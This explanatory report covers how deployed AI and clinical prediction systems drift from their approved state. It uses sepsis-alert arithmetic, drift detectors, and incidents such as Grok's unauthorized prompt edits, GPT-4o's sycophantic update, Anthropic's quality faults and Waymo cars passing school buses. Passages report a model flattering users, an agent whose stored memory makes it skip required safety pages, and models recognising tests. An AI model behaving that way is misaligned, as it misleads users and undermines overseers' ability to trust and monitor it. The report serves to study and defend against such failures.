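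### How rarer sepsis spoils an unchanged alert

After a walk-in clinic near the invented hospital closed, sepsis became rarer among the hospital's patients, and the share of alerts that were true fell. Suppose a second hospital uses the same alert, which has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the share of its emergency patients with sepsis falls from 5% to 2%.

| Per 10,000 patients | 5% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
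|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 200 |
| True alerts | 425 | 170 |
| False alerts | 950 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,375 | 1,150 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 31% | 15% |

If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and π the prevalence, the share of true alerts is *s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)). When sepsis becomes less common, this share can fall from one in three to one in seven although the model is unchanged. The number of false alerts hardly changes, and the total number of alerts falls. A manager who tracks only the total would conclude that the burden on staff had eased, even though doctors now have to check more alerts to find each septic patient.

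The hospital can estimate the new prevalence, π, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. The alert flags 10% of patients without sepsis and 85% of those with it, so the flagged share of all patients is 0.10 + 0.75π. If the alert flags 11.5% of patients, the estimated prevalence is 2%. This estimate assumes pure label shift. If septic patients have also started to look different, the sensitivity is no longer 85% and the estimate is wrong.

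The correction for label shift is also mechanical. The odds of sepsis fall by a factor of (0.02/0.98) / (0.05/0.95), or about 0.39, for every patient, so a patient the model puts at 50% risk now has a risk of about 28%. The corrected risks are calibrated, but the correction adds no information. To get back to one true alert in three, the hospital would have to raise the threshold and miss more septic patients.

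Real alerts can do worse than this one. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of a widely used sepsis model from the software vendor Epic Systems across 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. They found that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis when they counted each patient once, but the figure was 4% when they counted every prediction separately. An investigator comparing an old figure with a new one has to check that both count the same thing, or a change of method will look like drift.

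### Detecting a change in the inputs

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. The investigator calculates a measure of the distance between a reference sample, usually the one used for certification, and a recent sample, then works out how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large if the distribution had not changed. If that probability is below a threshold fixed beforehand, usually 5%, the investigator treats the result as evidence of a shift.

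The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two samples in the cumulative shares of a single variable. Suppose 50% of the 1,000 patients in the reference sample were under 50, against 35% of 200 recent patients, and the gap is no larger at any other age. The largest gap is then 0.15. With samples of these sizes, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.11 only 5% of the time, so the test detects a shift. With 50 recent patients, the limit would be about 0.20, and the same ageing of the population would go undetected.

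Large samples cause the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male between two samples of 100,000. Most practitioners would consider this change trivial, but the test rejects the hypothesis of no change because chance would produce such a gap only 0.15% of the time. The test measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

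The *population stability index*, which banks use widely, is meant to measure size. It sorts cases into groups and compares the share *q* of each group in the reference sample with its recent share *p*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

Suppose the share of people under 50 has fallen from 50% in the reference sample to 35% now, the share aged 50 to 69 has stayed at 30%, and the share aged 70 or over has risen from 20% to 35%. The youngest group contributes −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.053, the middle group contributes nothing, and the oldest contributes 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084. The population stability index is about 0.14.

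Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the limit for a significant change lower, at 0.2. These limits are conventions and don't account for the number of cases. According to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), when nothing has changed, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the two sample sizes. With ten groups, 50 recent cases and a large reference sample, the index therefore averages about 0.18 without any drift.

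In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), Raj Shekhar Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on public census data with no drift, using a threshold of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 cases it did so on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. Maximum mean discrepancy, a method that compares many variables at once, almost never raised a false alarm. But it also almost never detected the change when Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, so the absence of an alarm was not evidence of stability. This is a small simulation on one dataset, but the chi-square formula also predicts the index's false alarms in small samples.

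### Watching the error rate itself

A hospital that learns the true outcomes can monitor errors directly, but it will want to check every day, and each check can raise a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on 30 independent days, has a 79% chance of raising at least one. *Sequential tests* control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the hospital checks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applied them to deployed models. Its method raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than an agreed amount, rather than whenever the data shift.

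The simplest sequential test works like a bet against the certificate. Suppose the certificate allows the alert to miss at most 15% of septic patients. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time doctors confirm a case of sepsis, the hospital multiplies the stake by 1.85 if the alert missed the patient and by 0.85 if it caught the patient. At a miss rate of exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The hospital raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games of this kind, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

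If the miss rate doubles to 30%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 45 septic patients. At a prevalence of 2%, that many septic patients correspond to about 2,250 emergency patients, so even good monitoring is slow when the outcome is rare.

Averaging can add to the delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for the first 12 months of monitoring and then jumps to 20%. With equal numbers of cases each month, the average is only 10.8% a month later and takes three months to reach 12%. An alarm can therefore come months after the change that caused it. Investigators should plot the errors week by week before they decide which event to blame.

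Several newer methods try to detect drift without outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between predictive models to separate shifts that damage performance from those that don't. It reports few false alarms under harmless shifts in tests on hospital data and standard benchmarks. Methods that don't use outcomes still can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *WATCH* (2025), which does need outcomes, adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when the stated uncertainty of the predictions stops being reliable. It also tries to distinguish concept drift from inputs unlike any in the original data. *What Changed?* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that *WATCH* detects strong drift much faster, with delays of 34 to 51 cases on an artificial benchmark.

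### A stability index of zero, and shifts that do no harm

Suppose 20% of a hospital's emergency patients have a fever, both before and after a new virus arrives. Before the virus, 15% of the feverish patients and 2.5% of the others had sepsis, or 5% of all patients. Afterwards, the virus causes most of the fevers, sepsis without fever is more common, and 5% of each group has sepsis.

The share of patients with fever is the same, so the stability index for temperature is exactly zero, and an alert that flags every feverish patient still flags 20% of all patients. Everything the hospital can count without a diagnosis looks normal. Sepsis is also as common as before, but the alert now catches 20% of septic patients instead of 60%, and the share of its alerts that are true has fallen from 15% to 5%.

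The same shift in age groups, with an index of 0.14, can also raise the alert's overall error rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the alert errs on 5% of patients under 70 and 15% of older ones, its overall error rate rises from 7% to 8.5% as the population ages. If it errs on 8% of patients in every group, the rate stays at 8%. If it errs on 10% of patients under 50 and 5% of everyone else, the rate falls from 7.5% to 6.75%.

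Once outcomes are known, the same arithmetic helps to separate the kinds of drift. Suppose the alert erred on 5% of patients under 70 and 15% of older ones when the hospital approved it, and its overall error rate has since risen from 7% to 10%. The new age mix accounts for 1.5 points of that rise. The other 1.5 points come from the alert getting worse within at least one age group. That suggests concept drift, though the cause could also be a change in the patients that the age groups are too coarse to show, such as many more patients over 90 among those over 70.

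Changes in individual links between inputs and outcomes need not damage a model either. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) compared periods in a register of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between periods. A model fitted to the earlier patients nevertheless ranked later patients by risk as well as it had ranked the earlier ones, because the changes partly cancelled out. But it predicted too many deaths in the most recent period, which a new baseline risk would correct.

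### The sepsis alert of April 2020

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the original version of Epic's sepsis alert. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the shutdown to the Covid-19 pandemic, which had changed the hospital's patients and led the alert to produce spurious warnings. They write that the shift fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Covid-19 also causes fever, so a high temperature was a weaker sign of bacterial infection than in the data used to build the model.

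*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that nurses complained of too many alerts, and that the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. No statistical monitor prompted the decision. The researchers counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, comparing the week that began three weeks before each system's first case with the week that began three weeks after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and had passed 1,500 two weeks later.

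Another explanation for part of this, from Wong and colleagues, is that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But cancelling operations only removes patients, so it cannot add alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have made up about 14% of the smaller population. The other 410 alerts a day must come from new patients, or from existing ones whose condition had changed.

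It is harder to say whether those alerts were wrong, because neither publication gives the alert's accuracy before and after. The rise in alerts was measured, but the claim that the link between fever and sepsis changed is based on the clinicians' judgement. Organ failure caused by a virus can also count as sepsis, so some alerts may have been correct under the Sepsis-3 definition but still useless to staff whose routine was built around bacterial infection. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources. The evidence clearly supports a change in the inputs, while concept drift is plausible but unproven.

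Researchers at the same university also tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. They calculated its area under the curve (AUROC), the ranking measure on which the Sepsis ImmunoScore reached 0.81. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63. Only 12% of the patients Epic's model flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) later pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65.

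The pandemic cannot explain the 2019 result. The researchers traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. But even before the pandemic, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures as evidence of early warning had a certificate that did not support that claim. As with Ariane 5, the two findings need different remedies, because adjusting the alert to the pandemic would not have changed the definition of sepsis.

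### How often deployed models degrade

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one Russian medical organisation for 18 to 24 months. All had passed validation, and nobody changed their models, thresholds or intended use, but all four got worse. The sepsis system's AUROC was 0.80 in validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 after that. Its *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, worsened sooner, so someone who checked only the AUROC after six months would have missed the problem. The calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69, meaning that the predictions had become too extreme.

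Models elsewhere show a similar pattern over longer periods. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) applied a model of severe tooth loss, built on 2016 data, to American survey data up to 2024. Its AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by 2024 there were 79 actual cases for every 100 predicted. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023, and accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all of them. A monitoring procedure recalibrated the models two, four and six times, which kept calibration stable in all three but restored accuracy only in the model that predicted hospital readmission.

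Model performance does not always decline over time. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of computer workload on 16 series and found no general gradual decline, only sudden rises in error on some machines. An older, much-quoted study by Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a guide for pathology departments, rightly warns that this figure does not estimate how many deployed tools will degrade. None of these studies drew a random sample of systems in use, so they show that degradation is common but do not give a rate an investigator could use as a starting probability.

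### How well detectors predict a loss of performance

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns pre-trained models for tabular data, gives the clearest measurement of harmless alarms. On four public datasets, covering hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and census records, every general-purpose detector distinguished the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Yet the loss of accuracy was below the study's threshold for harm, 4.84 percentage points. Accuracy depends only on how many cases fall where the model is wrong, so cases can shift among the regions where it is right without lowering accuracy. However, a loss of four points, which is below the threshold, would matter a great deal in an emergency department.

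Drift detectors also miss real losses in performance. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model met its targets for about five months. In its second test period, the share of its warnings that were correct fell sharply, though it still caught nearly the same share of departing customers. Neither the stability index nor the share of missing values explained the drop. A fall in the number of customers leaving would produce this pattern, as it did for the sepsis alert, but so would more false alarms among customers who stayed.

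The prevalence formula can also show that a suspected cause is too small to explain a decline in performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of warnings that are correct, fell by 24% over four periods. The steepest fall coincided with a drop in the fraud rate from 3.49% to 3.13%. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, that change in the fraud rate would lower F1 by 11% at most, so the fraud itself or the honest transactions had probably changed as well. Retrained models did better than the original but also declined.

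A hospital's choice of what to monitor matters a lot. In Kopanitsa's four systems, changes in patient demographics had almost no association with the loss of calibration. In three of the systems, the strongest association was with missing inputs, such as recent vital signs that staff had not yet entered. In the fourth, it was with a change in which inputs were available at all. These are correlations from one organisation, but they suggest that investigators should examine how data reached the model as well as who the patients were.

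Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor applied a two-sample test to the outputs of a classifier, so it did not need data on patient outcomes. At one hospital it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, although that switch alters what a detectable result means. It also found no shift when the researchers compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data. With a moving window of 14 days, it detected the shift in April 2020, the month in which Michigan switched off its alert.

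## Drift in the deployed system

If neither the patients nor their diseases have changed, the next possibility is that the system itself has. The company that hosts the model may have updated it, or someone may have edited the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request to a language model. A tool the system calls may return something different, or a fault in the computers that run the model may corrupt its answers. An agent can accumulate memories that change what it does, and a security patch can change a product from its certified version.

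Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, groups three of these as change-induced failures: silent model updates; "tool-contract drift", in which a tool stops behaving as documented; and "prompt-change propagation", in which a small prompt edit alters many of an agent's actions. Iyer argues that ordinary change management handles them poorly because it assumes each change is a separate, recorded event. Iyer scored hypothetical teams on whether they could detect and contain each kind of failure and assign responsibility for it. For change-induced failures, coverage was high for teams that mix ordinary software with AI and medium for teams that mainly run AI agents. These scores follow from assumptions about what each team monitors and who is responsible for what, so they don't measure how often real teams fail.

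In one of Iyer's scenarios, a provider updates a model and its average output stays the same, but the spread grows. This is hard to notice even for a team that watches the outputs. Suppose a hospital's risk scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40, and separate software issues a warning above 0.50. If the standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the share of patients who trigger a warning rises from about 2% to about 16%. Because the average score and the data format are unchanged, the team responsible for the warnings will probably look for a bug in its own software first.

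A *silent failure* is one that triggers no alarm because every monitored signal looks normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent. The incidents were not a random sample, so the figure is not an estimate for AI systems in general. Silent failures happen because many monitors count errors and delays, and a changed model can still answer promptly in the right format. Visible faults get quicker attention. When a faulty configuration update disrupted OpenAI's login service on 25 July 2026, users saw errors, and all services had recovered within three hours of the first disruption (OpenAI, 2026).

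### Comparing the running system with the approved one

The basic check is to record a fingerprint of the configuration at approval and compare it with the running system. The fingerprint covers everything the deployer can read that shapes the system's behaviour, including the model version, prompt, tools, data sources and settings. For text such as a prompt, it can be a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one character is different. Each part needs its own entry, because investigators could tell from a single hash of the whole system that something had changed, but not what.

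Suppose the invented hospital's dose-copying program sends each referral letter to a language model that another company hosts. Six months after approval it copies a dose wrongly, and the comparison gives this result:

| Part | Approved | Running at the time of the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's version 3 | Provider's version 3 | Same |
| Prompt | Hash 7c1e | Hash 7c1e | Same |
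| Tools | Letter scanner 2.3 | Letter scanner 2.4 | Different |
| Data sources | January drug list | June drug list | Different |
| Settings | Randomness at zero | Randomness at zero | Same |

Neither difference proves a cause. The hospital presumably wants a current drug list, and the investigator still has to show that the new scanner affected this letter. Whether either change needed fresh approval depends on the hospital's rules. Changes to data sources can also alter what stored values mean, for example when a search system switches to a new embedding model (the component that turns text into numbers).

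The comparison is most useful for catching changes that nobody approved. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The new prompt directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and the chatbot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the edit circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. Better tests in that review would not have caught it. The statement doesn't give a time of detection, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours.

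Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports an earlier edit of this kind. In February, Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change. In both cases the chatbot followed its instructions, and a person broke the company's rule about changing them. Both are therefore drift in the deployed system, like the technician's unapproved update to the sepsis alert.

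A program that compared the live prompt with the approved one every minute could have flagged the May edit almost immediately, as long as the person who made it could not also change the approved copy. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks against unreviewed edits and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders review it, but they still have to trust that it is the one in use.

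Where the deployer takes the fingerprint also matters. As Ezell and colleagues point out, a developer's own app may add a system prompt that is absent when other companies call the same model directly, so two products with the same model name can be different systems. Even within one product, the model may receive more than the prompt file. On 7 July 2025, less than two months after the first incident, xAI updated code upstream of Grok, and the update brought back outdated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI noticed the replies the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

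xAI then ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Its explanation, as Engadget quotes it, does not mention whether anybody had reviewed the update. If the outdated instructions entered through the code, a hash of the current prompt file could have matched the approved one throughout. A hash of all the standing instructions that reached the model would not have matched.

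### Changes the deployer cannot see

A deployer can only fingerprint the parts of the system it can read. The model row in the hospital's table compares only version labels, so it will match even if the provider has changed the model behind the label or the machines that run it.

Running a fixed set of test prompts on a schedule fills part of this gap. At approval, the hospital sends, say, 200 invented referral letters through the live service several times and records how often the doses are correct. It then sends the same letters every day by the same route as real ones. If the error rate rises by more than chance would explain, and the hospital's own fingerprint hasn't changed, the cause is probably on the provider's side. Daily checks need the same protection against repeated false alarms as any other monitor. The letters should also resemble real ones, because models can often recognise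 a test.

The number of letters the hospital needs depends on the fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in its systems that lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

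Two more faults came from deployments on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting. The other came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision and so could rank different words highest. In August they fixed this and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But nobody knew that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, that sometimes gave completely wrong results.

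Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. According to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the root causes by 12 September. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. The company describes ordinary deployments and doesn't suggest that anybody bypassed a review, so these look like approved changes with unforeseen effects.

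Suppose the hospital had been sending its 200 daily test letters to Sonnet 4 that month, and that the service gets 5% of letters wrong when it routes them correctly and 30% wrong when it misroutes them. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected number of errors rises from 10 a day to 10.4. The hospital would need about 74,000 letters for an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a 5% false-alarm rate. If 16% are misrouted, the expected number is 18 a day, and the same kind of test on one day's letters would detect the fault about 72% of the time.

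This calculation assumes that the service routes each letter independently. Anthropic's routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. If the hospital had sent all 200 letters in one conversation, most of them would probably have gone to the same kind of server. A provider can test more efficiently than its customers because it can send the same prompts to each group of servers separately. This would make a faulty group easy to identify, however little traffic it handled. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems serving real users.

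### Updates that passed review

Enforcing review might have stopped the Grok edit of May 2025, but it would not have stopped the update that made GPT-4o flatter users a few weeks earlier, because OpenAI had reviewed that update and decided to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

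OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, although OpenAI's published standard for model behaviour discourages it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good test and trial results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. One suspected cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The user trial was a weak check on that signal because it also relied partly on what users liked.

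The class of the incident depends on whose certificate an investigator considers. OpenAI approved the update on evidence that did not cover sycophancy, so the fault lay in the approval itself. But if a counselling service had soundly tested ChatGPT in March and approved it for its staff, the same event would have been drift for that service. The service would have had difficulty anticipating it, because the model was still called GPT-4o and OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, as it expected the change to be fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

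Anthropic had a comparable episode in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, all of which had been through internal testing:

| Change | In effect | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
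| Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed an idle session, with a bug that repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | The bug appeared only after an hour's idleness, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | The first set of evaluations showed no loss, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The second change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Scheduled test prompts would probably have missed the bug too, because a test that opens a new session each time never resumes an idle one. After the incident, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code with access to all the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

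Anthropic's direct service to developers was unaffected throughout, so a company that recorded only the model's name would have found no difference. To detect the changes, it would also have needed to record the version of Claude Code and the effort setting. Anthropic explained the effort change in a message inside the product, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

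Finding the cause can take much longer when a fault depends on the user's own machine. On 31 October 2025 OpenAI published *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. It reported a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller problems, with no single large fault. The developer Fitch later identified a further cause, described in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security change released on 1 October had altered the environment variables, the settings that programs inherit from their surroundings, for programs that Codex started. Fitch says that the system fell back without any obvious error message, and only in released versions on certain setups. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. This is Fitch's own account, but it links to the public bug report and the fix.

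### Patching a certified product

Leaving the approved configuration is sometimes the sensible choice. A Common Criteria certificate covers only one version of a product. As Patel (2026) explains in *SoK*, a study of how such evaluations fail, an operator must therefore either install a security patch and leave the certified version, or stay on that version and run software with a known weakness. The scheme's process for changed products should resolve this, but Patel finds that it moves more slowly than attackers do.

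The dilemma also shows a limit of configuration comparison. If attackers get into an unpatched firewall through a weakness published after its certification, its configuration still matches the certificate exactly, but the evidence no longer supports relying on it. In the evaluations Patel describes, assessors search public sources for known weaknesses and test whether they apply, so their examination does not cover weaknesses discovered later. This is also drift, because attackers' knowledge has changed even though the firewall has not. If attackers are already using the weakness, patching is usually the better choice, because leaving the firewall unpatched preserves the certificate but leaves the weakness exploitable. After patching, the operator has to rely on the vendor's own assurance that the patch changed nothing else important.

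Certified products also drift from their certified configuration without any update. Patel describes administrators who enable an older form of encryption for one old client, or forget to switch off a troubleshooting setting. Some devices lose a certified setting when they restart. None of these changes triggers a warning, and no one is assigned to look for them. Patel recommends a command that shows whether a device is in its certified configuration, and instructions that state which updates preserve it. Patel bases this account on published evaluation documents and work at one accredited laboratory, and doesn't estimate how common these failures are.

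### Runtime assurance for agents with memory

Comparing configurations works poorly for an agent with long-term memory, because its stored state is meant to change. Suppose the invented hospital uses an agent to check laboratory results and page doctors about dangerous ones. A doctor replies that she needs no more pages about a patient's high potassium, which she is already treating. The agent stores a note that high potassium needs no page. A week later it fails to page anyone about another patient's high potassium. The model, prompt, tools and settings are still as approved. A hash of the memory would differ from the approved one, but it would have differed every day since approval.

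Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) address this problem in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, one of which is *runtime assurance*. Under this principle, an agent may change after release, but its accumulated state and actions must continue to satisfy the properties validated before release, even as its inputs and environment change. For the hospital's agent, one such property would be that a doctor receives a page about every dangerous result unless that patient's doctor has declined it.

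The report divides the work among several parties. Developers should check new information before the agent writes it to long-term memory and save checkpoints so operators can restore an earlier state. Deployers set the thresholds for intervention and the rules on what the agent may remember. Cloud platforms keep sessions separate and clear each one when it ends. Monitoring for drift must run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports. In the hospital's case, the agent's log might show that it handled every result correctly, because no page was due according to the agent's own note.

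Bengio and colleagues cite work from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which an agent's memory of particular incidents weakened its safe behaviour, so the risk is more than hypothetical. The remedies they describe are mostly ones that companies already use or recommend, and they do not measure how well these work. They treat self-improving agents as an open problem. Clearing an agent's memory after each session keeps it closer to its approved state but loses the benefits of memory.

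Checkpoints can also help an investigator find the cause. If the hospital's agent fails on a set of test results with its current memory but passes with the memory saved at approval, and everything else is the same, the change in memory explains the difference. The investigator can then test the checkpoint halfway between the two and keep halving the interval. With 180 daily checkpoints, about eight rounds are enough to find the day on which the agent stored the faulty note, provided that the note stayed in memory from then on. Each round may need several repeats because the agent's answers can vary from run to run.

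## Rule violations inside approved conditions

Sometimes a system breaks a rule even though it matches the approved version, its patients are the usual ones, and the case lies inside the approved conditions. In the invented hospital, the record showed the 58-year-old man's sepsis alert as closed after 12 minutes, though no clinician had reviewed it. That entry has at least four possible explanations.

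The hospital may never have checked the rule, if it tested sensitivity and specificity on 1,000 adults but nobody looked at a default setting that closes any alert left unopened for 12 minutes. Or it may have checked the rule only in typical cases. In that case, staff reviewed every test alert in time on quiet afternoons, but the software closes the oldest alert whenever more than 20 are open, which first happened on the night the man arrived.

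Third, two rules may have conflicted. The hospital may also have set the software to close a patient's alert when he changes beds, to spare staff duplicate alarms, and a porter moved this man after 12 minutes. Finally, a person may have given the system a wrong instruction. A clerk could have closed the alert, believing it belonged to somebody who had gone home.

If the hospital never checked the rule, the investigator has to re-examine the certificate, where the hospital listed review within 30 minutes as an approved property. If the hospital had no evidence for that property, the certificate was not valid on that point, and the fault lies in the approval. If the hospital had left the rule off the list, the certificate could still have been valid, but it would have given no assurance about reviews.

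*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) separates an agent's permissions from the rules for using them. In its example, a compliance agent may file reports of suspicious transactions but must never tell the customer about them. The agent could break the law by telling the customer, even while taking only permitted actions.

Tuan and Sanyal also had language models write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and measured how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered. The best method covered 48.3%, and a common method based on invented user personas covered 33.1%. To keep the comparison fair, they withheld 30% of the structured rulebook that the best method worked from, so a developer with the whole rulebook might cover more.

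They also describe a bank's screening agent that handled 27 new customers correctly in a trial but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting had stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent checked the list as the rule required, but the check failed on those names.

### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus) extended. Cars run by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, broke this rule repeatedly in the school year that began in August 2025. No US regulator had certified the driving software in advance. Waymo decides when a release is ready, so the certification in this case is the company's own sign-off.

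*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with nobody at the controls approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a news report. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from its angle.

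NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one report, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that similar events had probably happened before.

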